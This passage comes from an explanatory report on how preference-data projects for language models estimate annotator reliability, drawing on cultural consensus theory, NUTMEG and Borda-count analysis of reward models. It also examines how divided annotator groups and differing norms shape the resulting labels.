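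To estimate the chance that a label is reversed, Xu and colleagues use the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the model's scores for the two responses. They expect long or unusual text to be harder to judge, and their method can learn, for example, that labels on long responses are less dependable. The method doesn't use the annotator's identity, so it would treat a careful expert and a careless annotator identically if they judged the same pair. Their proof that the estimates converge also assumes that the preference model's predictions are already correct, much like the theorem for RE-PO.

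Other researchers combine the two approaches. Hosseini and colleagues describe work by Czempin and colleagues (2025) in which an annotator's multiplier can vary with the situation. Czempin and colleagues choose which version of the trained model to keep by testing each one on a small set of trusted labels. These labels provide a source of correction from outside the crowd, but estimating a varying multiplier for each annotator requires many more labels than estimating a single score.

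### Do the gains show that the scores are right?

The results give reasonable evidence that treating some labels as doubtful improves preference training. RE-PO and RGPO improved most scores across several training methods and three small base models (7 or 8 billion parameters). Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the labels that disagree most with the model, so it makes sense that weakening or removing some of them helps.

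There is much less evidence that the methods identified reliable annotators. RE-PO made its largest gains with one reliability value for a whole dataset, and RGPO made gains on HelpSteer2 with scores for column positions. Both methods can therefore improve a model without estimating each annotator's reliability.

The scores also differ widely between methods. On MultiPref, RE-PO gives most of the 227 annotators a reliability close to 1, with a tail of lower values, while RGPO's average is 0.646. This is partly because they define reliability differently, with RE-PO considering two possible answers and RGPO three. RE-PO's scores also depend on the starting value the researchers choose, and a higher one moves most annotators closer to 1. Neither method's scores can serve as a fixed standard for deciding which annotators to pay or dismiss.

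A researcher could test whether individual scores contribute anything by randomly shuffling MultiPref's annotator identifiers, rerunning both methods and comparing the trained models. If the gains stayed the same, they would have come from the treatment of doubtful labels. If they shrank, the identifiers must have carried useful information about differences between annotators. Those differences might still be in taste, since an annotator who consistently prefers short answers would be scored as less reliable under either method if most others preferred long ones.

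## What does competence mean when the answer is a cultural norm?

Anthropologists also have to work without an answer key. A researcher who asks townspeople which diseases are contagious may want to know what the community believes, whatever a doctor would say. She doesn't know the community's answers in advance, or which people know them best. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement among informants (the people interviewed), using a method known as cultural consensus theory.

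Competence in this theory is the probability that a person knows the group's answer and doesn't have to guess. The group's answer can be false. In one of Romney and colleagues' datasets, 17 of 24 people in a Guatemalan town said that polio isn't contagious. The method would almost certainly infer "not contagious" as the culture's answer, and anyone who said that polio spreads from person to person would get a lower competence estimate for it. This is what a developer needs if the labels are meant to record a community's norm, but it would mislead a developer who wants facts.

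### Three assumptions

Romney and colleagues first assume a common truth, meaning that one answer key applies to everyone interviewed. This assumption fails if half of a panel comes from a community where a short reply to a condolence message is polite and the other half comes from one where it is curt, because the two halves have different answer keys.

They also assume that people answer independently once the key is fixed, which is the same conditional independence that the Dawid-Skene model assumes. Researchers who know the key can check this by marking each answer right or wrong. The raw answers of two knowledgeable people should be strongly correlated, but their marks should be almost uncorrelated. If two people keep missing the same questions, something besides knowledge of the key connects their answers.

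The last assumption is that the questions are of one kind, so that each person has the same competence on every question. Romney and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but their simulations suggested that the method still works when the questions differ fairly widely in difficulty. They are more cautious about individual answers, because the method can give a wrong answer, without any warning, to a question that doesn't belong with the others.

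These assumptions rule out questions of personal taste. Romney and colleagues write that the questions must concern a shared belief system, and that "preference" data need other kinds of models. The theory therefore suits labels that record a community's norms much better than labels that record taste.

### Knowing, guessing and matching

As in MACE, each person either knows the answer or guesses. Here people guess evenly among the L possible answers, so the probability of a correct answer from a person with competence D is:

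P(correct) = D + (1 − D) / L

The next table shows the ways two people can give the same answer. The example uses competences of 0.7 and 0.5 and five options.

| How the answers match | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer | D₁D₂ | 0.35 |
| The first knows it and the second guesses it | D₁(1 − D₂) / L | 0.07 |
| The second knows it and the first guesses it | D₂(1 − D₁) / L | 0.03 |
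| Both guess and pick the same option | (1 − D₁)(1 − D₂) / L | 0.03 |

The four probabilities add up to 0.48. In general, the sum simplifies to D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) / L, so a researcher who observes a match rate M can recover the product of the two competences:

D₁D₂ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

Here that gives (5 × 0.48 − 1) / 4 = 0.35. With two options, the formula becomes the one that gave Ana, Ben and Cleo's accuracies from their agreement rates.

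Matching answers are more informative when a question has more options, because people who are guessing then rarely pick the same one. Romney and colleagues found that about five true-false questions were needed to equal the test-retest reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question. A choice between two responses is as uninformative as a true-false question.

### From matches to competences and answers

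A group of N people gives N(N − 1)/2 match rates but has only N unknown competences. With more than three people there are more equations than unknowns, and because of sampling error no set of competences will satisfy every equation exactly. Romney and colleagues use the minimum residual method, a type of factor analysis, to find the competences whose products come closest to the observed values.

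They tested this on 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, who answered 40 true-false questions of general knowledge, such as whether Albany is the capital of New York. The researchers knew the correct answers but left them out of the calculation. The competences they estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the answer key.

They then repeated the analysis with just four students, two strong and two weak. The estimated competences were 0.36 for student 2, 0.90 for student 5, 0.76 for student 9 and 0.12 for student 29. The products of these values roughly reproduce the corrected match rates:

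| Students | Same answer, out of 40 | Corrected match rate | Product of estimated competences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 27 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 9 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2 and 29 | 22 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 9 | 34 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5 and 29 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9 and 29 | 23 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The method infers the answers using the same log-odds weights as before, which for two options equal log((1 + D) / (1 − D)). On one question, student 5 answered "true" and the other three answered "false". Student 5's weight almost exactly equalled the combined weight of the other three, so "true" had a probability of 0.4999. The four students' weighted votes gave the right answer to 37 of the 40 questions, and all three errors were on questions where the students had split two against two.

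With all 41 students, the method got one question wrong, because most students believed that an actor called Burton had played Spartacus. Romney and colleagues report that the inferred probabilities for the full group were very close to 0 or 1, so the method probably gave this wrong answer as high a probability as its correct ones.

This is good evidence that the calculation works when people have learned the same facts to different degrees. For norms, there is no independent answer key to check the calculation against, so the evidence is indirect. James Boster asked Aguaruna people to identify manioc plants in their gardens, and those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again. Linda Garro found that healers and older women in a Mexican town agreed more about disease than other women did. Both results fit the idea that agreement reflects knowledge,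 although people who share a habit would also be consistent and agree with each other.

### How many people does it take?

Romney and colleagues calculated how many people a researcher needs to settle true-false questions, depending on the people's average competence. A question is settled when one answer reaches the required probability. The table shows some of their results.

| Probability required | Share of questions settled | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 |
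|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 29 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 99% | well over 30 | 23 | 16 |

The entry of 9 is for people with competence 0.7, who are each right 85% of the time on a true-false question. If nine such people split 6–3, the odds in favour of the majority are (0.85 / 0.15)³, or about 182 to 1, which is a probability above the required 0.99. A 5–4 split gives odds of less than 6 to 1. At least six of the nine will be right on about 97% of questions.

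Preference projects usually collect fewer judgements than this. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors implies an average competence of about 0.67, if the theory applies to their comparisons. Settling 95% of pairs at a probability of 0.95 would take between 6 and 11 people per pair. Anthropic's 63% agreement implies a competence of about 0.51, which would require about 17 people. It also implies an average correlation between annotators of 0.26, and Romney and colleagues warn that their assumptions probably fail if this correlation is much below 0.3.

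Even when a panel is large enough to settle the answers, its responses may not show which members know more. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) offers a statistical test of whether people's competences differ at all. Luck matters a lot in short questionnaires. If all 41 students had had a competence of 0.5, their scores on 40 questions would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.14 on the competence scale. The actual standard deviation was 0.19, so chance could account for roughly half of the variance.

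### Testing for a single culture

If everyone shares one answer key, the table of corrected match rates contains a single pattern, apart from sampling error. Its first eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the main pattern, should be much larger than the second. Researchers commonly require no negative competences and a ratio of at least 3 to 1, which is a conventional cut-off. *N of questions*, a presentation on consensus analysis, sets minimums of 4 for the ratio and 0.50 for the average first-factor loading, or estimated competence. The student data had a ratio of about 5.

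In Romney and colleagues' Guatemalan data, one set of questions passed and one failed. Weller had asked townspeople to sort 27 diseases twice, first by whether they were contagious and then by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines.

| | Contagion | Hot and cold |
|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variance explained by the first factor | 69% | 23% |
| Variance explained by the second factor | 8% | 20% |
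| Informants with negative values | 0 | 11 |
| Average correlation between informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |

The hot-cold answers might have come from two groups with opposite beliefs, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 12 people who had positive values. The first two factors were again almost equal, at 24% and 22%. They concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines, although many writers had described the distinction as a cultural belief across Latin America. A majority vote would still have labelled every disease hot or cold, despite the lack of shared beliefs.

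### What the test can miss

The test is worse at detecting two cultures that mostly agree. Suppose a panel has two equal-sized groups, everyone is equally competent, and the groups' keys differ on some two-way questions. Without sampling error, the ratio of the first two eigenvalues equals the share of questions on which the keys agree divided by the share on which they differ. If the keys differ on 20% of questions, the ratio is 4 to 1 and nobody's estimated competence is negative. The panel then passes the test for a single culture, even if all the questions the developer cares about are in the disputed 20%.

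Small groups are even easier to miss. If a tenth of the panel follows an answer key unrelated to the majority's, the ratio is 9 to 1 and the minority's estimated competences are near zero. Its members will look like they are guessing, even if they know their own community's norms perfectly.

The test also can't identify what the annotators have in common. Suppose they know nothing about a community's norm, but each picks the longer response with probability s and otherwise guesses. Their match rates follow the equation above, with s in place of D. The analysis then finds one large factor and no negative values, so the panel passes. But its "competences" measure how strongly each person favours length. A suggestion displayed on the screen would have the same effect if annotators followed it to different degrees. Passing the test makes a single common influence plausible, but a researcher needs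 other evidence that this influence is knowledge of the norm.

*Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)* (Lacy and Snodgrass, 2016) proposes checking how well the inferred key and competences predict people's individual answers, which measures more directly how much the key explains. It doesn't solve the problem of shared habits, though, since a key based on length would also predict the answers of people who favour length.

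### Guessing habits, hard questions and graded answers

If annotators share a habit of guessing one option more often than the other, the original model can overestimate their competence. Suppose two annotators never read the responses, and each chooses the second one 90% of the time. They match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs, and the corrected match rate is 0.64, so both appear to have a competence of 0.8.

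Romney and colleagues recommend comparing the results with a version based on covariance, which would be zero for these two annotators. Assfalg and Erdfelder (2012) instead use maximum likelihood to estimate people's competences, their guessing tendencies and the answer key. They varied each of these in a memory experiment and found that the method gave valid estimates.

The theory now covers other types of answer too. Batchelder, Anders and Oravecz describe versions for true-false, ordered and continuous responses. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, set out the continuous version, which Royce Anders and others developed. It describes a response in three steps:

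1. The culture's answer to question k is a position on a scale, Tₖ.
2. Person i forms an impression, Tₖ plus a random error. The standard deviation of the error is λₖ / Eᵢ, where λₖ is the question's difficulty and Eᵢ is the person's competence.
3. The person turns this impression, Y, into a response aᵢY + bᵢ. A large aᵢ stretches responses towards the ends of the scale, and bᵢ shifts them all in one direction.

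Someone with a competence of 2 has a typical error of 0.5 on a question of difficulty 1 and 1 on a question of difficulty 2. Competence here can be any positive number, so it no longer means the share of answers a person knows.

The third step could be useful for graded preference labels. Suppose two annotators have the same impression, 0.5 in favour of a response, but one has a = 1 and the other has a = 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, they answer 0.62 and 0.82. This model can learn from the second annotator's other answers that she tends to use the ends of the scale, which would address the weakness of simple averages in the HelpSteer datasets.

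### Several answer keys

In 2012, Anders and Batchelder extended the true-false model to populations with more than one culture. Their model estimates several answer keys, assigns each person to one, and measures their competence against it. An annotator from Sabah who gives 1963 as the year of Malaysia's independence could then be fully competent by her own group's key. Anders, Alario and Batchelder present CCTpack, software for this kind of analysis, in *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups*.

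Researchers still have to decide how many answer keys there are. They can count the large eigenvalues of the matrix of correlations between people, but this becomes difficult when many answers are missing. The original models also treat every question separately, so they can't use the answer to one question to predict the answer to a similar one.

Gürkan and Suchow's 2023 model addresses both problems. It uses a Dirichlet process, a statistical method that lets the data determine the number of groups, up to a set limit. It represents each item as an embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained neural network produces from text or an image. Each culture has its own weights on these numbers, and the weighted sum gives the culture's answer, so the model can predict a culture's view of a joke or a face that nobody has rated.

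The model was fitted to 40 sets of judgements about jokes, faces, risks, leaders and food. In most sets, about a fifth of the items were held out for testing. None of the 40 was best described by a single culture. On average the model divided people into 4.8 groups, and in 23 of the sets at least half the people belonged to one group. Allowing several cultures raised the average share of variance explained on held-out items from 33% to 41%.

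The number of groups the model finds is weaker evidence of separate cultures than an improvement in its predictions. The model divided people into 12 groups by sense of humour, yet it predicted their ratings of new jokes no better than a single-culture version, and both explained 27% of the variance. It also split 19 food experts into two groups without improving its predictions. Dirichlet process models often add small groups to absorb unusual patterns of answers, so a group may not reflect a separate culture. In most of the other datasets, the model's predictions did improve.

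The same researchers used a related model in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) to analyse a nationally representative survey from September 2021, in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about the risks, benefits, uses and regulation of AI. They found four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One of the smaller groups was consistently more positive than the rest, and another consistently more negative. These two groups may have different views of AI, or they may use the response scale differently. The model allows for individual shifts along the scale, but a shift that a whole group shares is hard to distinguish from a shared opinion.

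### Language models as members of a culture

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied the theory to language models' answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and experiences. They chose five "single-culture" countries with little ethnic diversity (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and five "multi-culture" countries with much more (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States). Ten language models answered 146 questions under six prompts, giving 60 sets of answers per country.

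The researchers first pooled people and models from each country and estimated their competence together. People had the highest average competence on subjects such as well-being, migration and social trust, but some models exceeded the human average on others. Pothugunta and Lalor note that a high score only means closeness to the majority's pattern of answers, and shouldn't be taken as evidence of better cultural knowledge.

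They then estimated separate answer keys for people and models. The table shows how often the two keys agreed and how much more variance the first factor explained among models than among people.

| Subject | Keys agree, single-culture | Keys agree, multi-culture | Extra variance explained, single-culture | Extra variance explained, multi-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | 80% | +12.1 points | +22.8 points |
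| Religious values | 80% | 100% | +17.6 points | +16.7 points |
| Science and technology | 48% | 36% | +15.0 points | +20.2 points |
| Economic values | 32% | 28% | +8.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Well-being | 36% | 44% | −30.5 points | −3.1 points |

On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same answers as people but agreed with each other more than people did, a pattern Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and economics, the models agreed with each other on answers that often differed from people's. On well-being in single-culture countries, the models didn't match the human answers and agreed with each other less than people did.

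After correction for multiple tests, the only significant difference between the two groups of countries was that the gap in variance explained on well-being was larger in single-culture countries. With five countries in each group, the study could easily have missed other differences. It also fitted one answer key per country, so it doesn't show whether countries such as Malaysia have several.

Consensus inflation may have a simpler explanation than a failure to represent human diversity. The survey asked people for their own answers, whereas most of the prompts asked a model how someone from the country would answer. A panel that identified the typical answer perfectly would be unanimous, even if people's own answers varied. Each model also contributed six sets of answers, which are unlikely to be independent.

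Pothugunta and Lalor also depart from the original theory by taking the absolute value of each person's position on the first factor, so negative competences can't appear. Someone who consistently gave the opposite of the group's answers would score as highly competent, and the analysis loses one of the two usual checks that the group shares a single culture. Some of the questions aren't about norms. The well-being questions ask how often a family has gone without food or medicine, so an unusual answer may only reflect what happened to that family that year.

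### Could developers use this for preference labels?

Pothugunta and Lalor say the theory has had limited use in machine learning, and give one example, a system by Van Buskirk and colleagues that infers gender from names. The main obstacle to using it on preference data is that the original method compares people who have all answered the same questions, whereas MultiPref's annotators judged very few of the same pairs. Gürkan and Suchow's use of embeddings could help, since it carries information between similar items much as a reward model does, but they didn't test it on pairs of chatbot responses.

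A developer could collect suitable data on a small scale, for example by asking 20 people from one community to each judge the same 100 pairs by what their community would find acceptable. The developer should randomize the response order so that a habit of choosing the second response doesn't look like agreement about content. If the answers failed the single-culture test, as the hot-cold data did, the developer would have good reason not to give each pair a single label.

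## What happens when groups of annotators hold different norms?

Suppose 80% of a project's annotators belong to group X and 20% to group Y. Group X thinks a chatbot should criticise people's work bluntly, and group Y thinks it should be gentle. They prefer opposite responses on half the pairs and the same response on the other half. Everyone is careful and always reports their own group's norm. The project collects five judgements per pair from annotators chosen at random, so disputed pairs turn out like this:

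| Y annotators among the five | Probability | Vote | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.8% | 5–0 | X's answer |
| 1 | 41.0% | 4–1 | X's answer |
| 2 | 20.5% | 3–2 | X's answer |
| 3 or more | 5.8% | 3–2 or wider | Y's answer |

The vote is unanimous on a third of the disputed pairs, so those pairs show no sign of a dispute. More judgements per pair would reveal more disputes but make Y's answer win even less often. With 15 judgements per pair, Y would hold a majority on only 0.4% of pairs.

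If groups X and Y disagree on half the pairs and the answers inferred by the Dawid-Skene model always follow X, a member of Y who applies her group's norm without error matches those answers half the time. The model estimates her accuracy at 50% and gives her a weight of log(0.5/0.5) = 0, the same as for someone who clicks at random, so it ignores her votes even on pairs where both groups agree. If the groups disagreed on 60% of pairs, her weight would be log(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41, and the model would treat her vote for one response as evidence for the other.

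A project that dismissed everyone with an estimated accuracy below 60% would lose all of group Y. Agreement between two randomly chosen annotators would then rise from 84% to 100%, which would look like an improvement in quality.

The votes contain evidence that Y's members aren't guessing. Any two members of Y agree on every pair, whereas two people clicking at random would agree on about half. The Dawid-Skene model can't account for this agreement because it assumes that annotators' errors are unrelated, and every member of Y makes the same "errors".

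### One answer per group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) addresses this problem by extending MACE, the model in which an annotator either knows the answer or guesses. NUTMEG assumes that each group has its own correct answer to each item. An annotator gives her group's answer with probability θ, which measures her competence. Otherwise she "spams", meaning she picks a label according to her own guessing habits. The paper uses the word for any departure from the group's answer, whether careless, hostile or sincere.

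Suppose four X annotators choose the first response and one Y annotator chooses the second. Her θ is 0.8, and when she spams she picks either response with equal probability. She would therefore vote for the second response 90% of the time if it were Y's answer and 10% of the time if it weren't. NUTMEG gives a 90% probability that Y prefers the second response, regardless of how X voted, because it initially treats every possible answer for each group as equally likely.

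To learn her θ, NUTMEG relies mainly on items that other members of Y also judged. With five judgements per item and a 20% minority, these make up about 59% of her items. If nobody from Y judged an item, NUTMEG can estimate Y's answer from other items on which X gave the same answer, but this estimate is no better than chance when the groups differ on half the items.

### How well did NUTMEG recover the minority's answers?

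Ivey and colleagues simulated 150 annotators, split 80/20 between two groups, who labelled 500 items with two possible answers. Each item received five labels, so each annotator labelled about 17 items on average. They varied the share of items on which the groups differed (0 to 100%) and the average spamming rate (0 to 25%). They compared NUTMEG with majority vote, Dawid-Skene, MACE and two other models.

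All the methods recovered the majority group's answers well. As the groups differed on more items, the five older methods recovered fewer of the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. Raising the spamming rate from 0 to 25% lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's answers by an average of 4.22%.

NUTMEG's competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with the annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE. But these averages include simulations in which the groups disagreed on nearly everything, where MACE is bound to fail because it assumes each item has one correct answer for all groups. NUTMEG's advantage is probably smaller when groups mostly agree.

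NUTMEG also overestimated how often groups differed when they rarely did, and underestimated it when they nearly always did. Ivey and colleagues suggest that a single unexpected label has more effect at these extremes. The even starting odds probably contribute, since when an item has only one Y annotator, a random answer that contradicts X looks like a real difference between the groups.

Another simulation varied the size of the minority, with spam at 10% and the groups differing on 20% of items. Five labels per item were enough to recover the minority's answers with 92% accuracy when it made up 30% of annotators, but even 15 weren't enough when it made up 10%. Much of this is because about a fifth of items would have no label from the smaller minority even with 15 labels each. A project would do better to assign two or three people from each group to every item than to buy more labels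 from randomly chosen annotators.

Ivey and colleagues then used real judgements from POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings that records annotators' gender, age, race and education. They trained classifiers on the pooled labels and tested how closely the predictions matched the spread of answers in each group, using only annotators whose ratings were not in the training data. NUTMEG's labels gave the best predictions for politeness. The methods didn't differ significantly for offensiveness, and they conclude that opinions about offensiveness didn't vary systematically between groups.

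The politeness result doesn't show that estimating competence helped. The classifier trained on NUTMEG's labels made a separate prediction for each group, whereas those trained on majority-vote and MACE labels made one prediction for everyone. A majority vote within each group would have been a better comparison, because it would also have allowed separate predictions.

### What if the groups are wrong?

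NUTMEG requires each annotator's group to be specified in advance, and its results depend on whether the chosen groups hold different norms. If X and Y were regions but a developer divided the annotators by gender, men and women would each be an 80/20 mixture of X and Y. NUTMEG would then infer X's answers for both genders and rate everyone from Y as a frequent spammer, much as MACE would. Ivey and colleagues mention grouping annotators by their answers instead, as the consensus models with several answer keys do, but they didn't test this.

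The model also assumes that everyone in a group shares the group's answers. If a member of Y sincerely holds X's norm, she matches Y's answers on only half the items, and NUTMEG lowers its estimate of her competence. NUTMEG therefore still treats a difference in norms as low competence when the difference is within a group.

Pooling annotators can hide large differences between groups. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 Merdeka Center poll of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% supported equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. But 27% of Malay respondents and 35% of East Malaysians did not take their group's majority view, and a model with one answer per group would treat them all as mistaken.

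### How much do groups differ over chatbot responses?

A developer needs people from different groups to judge the same responses, and few datasets provide this. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) presents data collected in late 2023 from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries. PRISM includes samples designed to match the British and American populations, but everyone spoke English, and participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They completed a survey about their values and background, then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two on their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

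PRISM's participants agreed much more about quality than about values. They rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. They rated the importance of a chatbot reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. Their backgrounds were somewhat related to the topics they chose, but people from varied backgrounds raised every topic.

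Participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so each prompt has only one annotator. If two groups prefer different kinds of response, they may have different norms, or they may have asked about different things. The ratings don't directly measure how often the groups would disagree about the same pair of responses.

DICES, a dataset of safety judgements, has many people rate each conversation. According to *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024), its raters are demographically balanced and judge harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports over 2.5 million ratings of 1,340 conversations, or about 1,900 per conversation. This many ratings give a precise picture of the disagreement, but its cause can remain unclear. The dataset's creators write that more work is needed to separate sincere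 disagreement from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items.

The best evidence about differences between countries comes from Meta's Community Alignment project. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice, and chose the best of four responses. The researchers had written or edited three of the responses, two to express opposite values and one to express a balanced position. The fourth was a standard response from a Llama model. Most prompts concerned two contrasts that researchers use to compare cultures: secular against traditional values, and self-expression against economic and physical security.

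On these prompts, countries differed little on the two contrasts, while people within each country differed widely. Grouping annotators by country would therefore have missed most of the variation. Some of the spread within countries must be chance, though, because each person's score on a contrast rests on about seven choices. Someone who picked randomly among the three edited responses would often score 0.35 or 0.65 instead of the neutral 0.5. Chance affects country averages much less, so the finding that countries differ little is more reliable. That finding may not hold for prompts about religion or politics.

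Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found that ordinary response pairs can hide differences between annotators. They sampled sets of four English responses from each of 21 models, and on average about 85% of a model's sets contained no response expressing traditional values. Annotators who favour such values can't show it if every response is secular. Asking a model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

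The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator made 67 comparisons. The dataset is far better suited than PRISM is to testing a model such as NUTMEG, because it combines shared prompts, annotator identifiers and demographic information.

Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, report bigger differences between countries. They asked five people in each of 12 countries whether an AI system in a short scenario was showing behaviours such as political bias or stereotyping. The majority answer was the same in every country on one of 11 questions, and on four it was "yes" in some countries and "no" in others. But panels of five vary a lot by chance. If people everywhere split 60–40 on a question, most of a five-person panel would give the less common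 answer 32% of the time, and 12 panels would almost certainly not all agree. Some of the variation may also come from the wording, because a language model adapted the scenarios to each culture.

*Hidden Consensus*, the Malaysian study of acceptable responses, provides little evidence about differences between groups. Chua and colleagues carefully recruited people from Malay, Chinese, Indian and East Malaysian indigenous backgrounds, but assigned prompts at random and didn't compare the groups. The study had 20 participants, and some categories contained only one person.

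The study's other results also look close to chance. All three judges accepted at least two responses on 21.5% of prompts, and random approvals at the same overall rate would produce about 18%. Chua and colleagues report that choosing a single winner for each prompt made response A look dominant, with 57 wins to 36 for B and 14 for C, although B received the most approvals. However, 44 of the 107 prompts had tied winners. If approvals were random and every tie went to the earliest letter, A would win about 56 prompts, B about 31 and C about 19. A's lead could therefore come mostly from how the researchers broke ties.

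### What a reward model learns from a divided panel

Most developers don't estimate group norms. They train one reward model on everyone's labels, without annotator identities as input. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that, in the idealised case mentioned earlier, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

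The reason is fairly simple. Training adjusts a response's score until its average predicted chance of winning equals the share of comparisons it actually wins:

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the alternatives z = Borda count of y

The left side rises as r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

Suppose a user asks for feedback on a bad poem, and X now makes up 60% of annotators and Y the other 40%. From best to worst, X ranks the possible replies blunt, gentle, vague, and Y ranks them gentle, vague, blunt.

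| Reply | Wins against blunt | Wins against gentle | Wins against vague | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Vague | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The blunt reply wins both of its head-to-head contests, but the gentle reply gets the highest score because it beats the vague one by such a wide margin. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known weakness of Borda-like training, which can fail to choose a reply that beats every other head-to-head. Some people would see the result as a strength, since nobody ranks the gentle reply last. With the original 80/20 split, the blunt reply has a Borda count of 80% and the gentle reply has 60%, so Y's first choice loses whether the winner is decided by Borda count or by head-to-head contests.

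The result also depends on how the developer handles the data. If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training, replies are ranked by how many contests they win, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* identifies as the Copeland rule. The blunt reply then comes first. It also comes first if the dataset omits the vague reply. Annotators could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in X falsely ranked the gentle reply last, its Borda count would fall to 40% and the blunt reply would win.

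Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. The average user gains 1.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone. Borda count ranks responses by average benefit if individual differences are similar for every response, which is plausible for random noise but not for a benefit that only one group receives.

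### Four ways to treat a disputed pair

Developers have several alternatives to ordinary pooling. The table shows how each would treat a pair of responses if 80% of people preferred one and 20% preferred the other.

| Method | Result for the disputed pair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| One label with group weights | The answer of the group with more weight | Annotators' groups and a choice of weights |
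| One label per group | A different answer for each group | Annotators' groups and enough labels from each |
| Full distribution | 80% and 20% | Many judgements per pair |
| Agreement across viewpoints | No winner | Annotators who judge many of the same items |

Group weights can correct for a panel that doesn't match the people it is meant to represent. For example, if the panel is four-fifths X but the users are half X and half Y, a developer could count each Y vote four times. But this works badly for single pairs with only five judgements each. If the two groups prefer different responses, a 4–1 vote for X's choice becomes a tie, a 3–2 vote becomes a clear win for Y's choice, and a 5–0 vote still goes to X's. The label then depends on how many members of Y happened to judge the pair.

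Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, propose averaging the groups' reward scores instead, which accounts for strength of preference. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' scores gives a result that doesn't change with arbitrary features of the scale. They also show that a developer can't learn this average from anonymous labels. Knowing that the same person gave two of the labels is enough for an approximate correction to DPO. To learn the average exactly and use all the data, the developer has to train separate reward models, which takes more compute.

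One of Shirali and colleagues' examples gives weaker support to their argument against Borda count. A third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count, which they call promoting mediocrity. But by their numbers it wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so the three summaries would get nearly the same score.

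With one label per group, a developer doesn't have to choose between the groups' norms during annotation, but someone still has to decide which group's labels apply when a person uses the chatbot. Guessing a user's group from her name or language could give her responses based on a stereotype of her culture. The reward model may have the same problem. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ten cultures and found that most relied heavily on surface features, such as the language of a response or explicit mentions of the culture. A model trained to satisfy group Y might learn to mention Y's customs more often without becoming gentler.

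Predicting a range of scores for each response avoids assigning annotators to groups. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to do this and tested them on Anthropic's data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The models explained less of the variation when the two kinds of judgement were mixed, and this difference could be used to detect that the labels followed different standards. Ranking responses by the low end of their range meant that a response had to be acceptable by both standards. This cut how often the best model preferred a harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, while its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture preferred harmful responses 25.1% of the time and was 68.2% accurate on helpfulness, so the best model was safer only when ranking by the low end.

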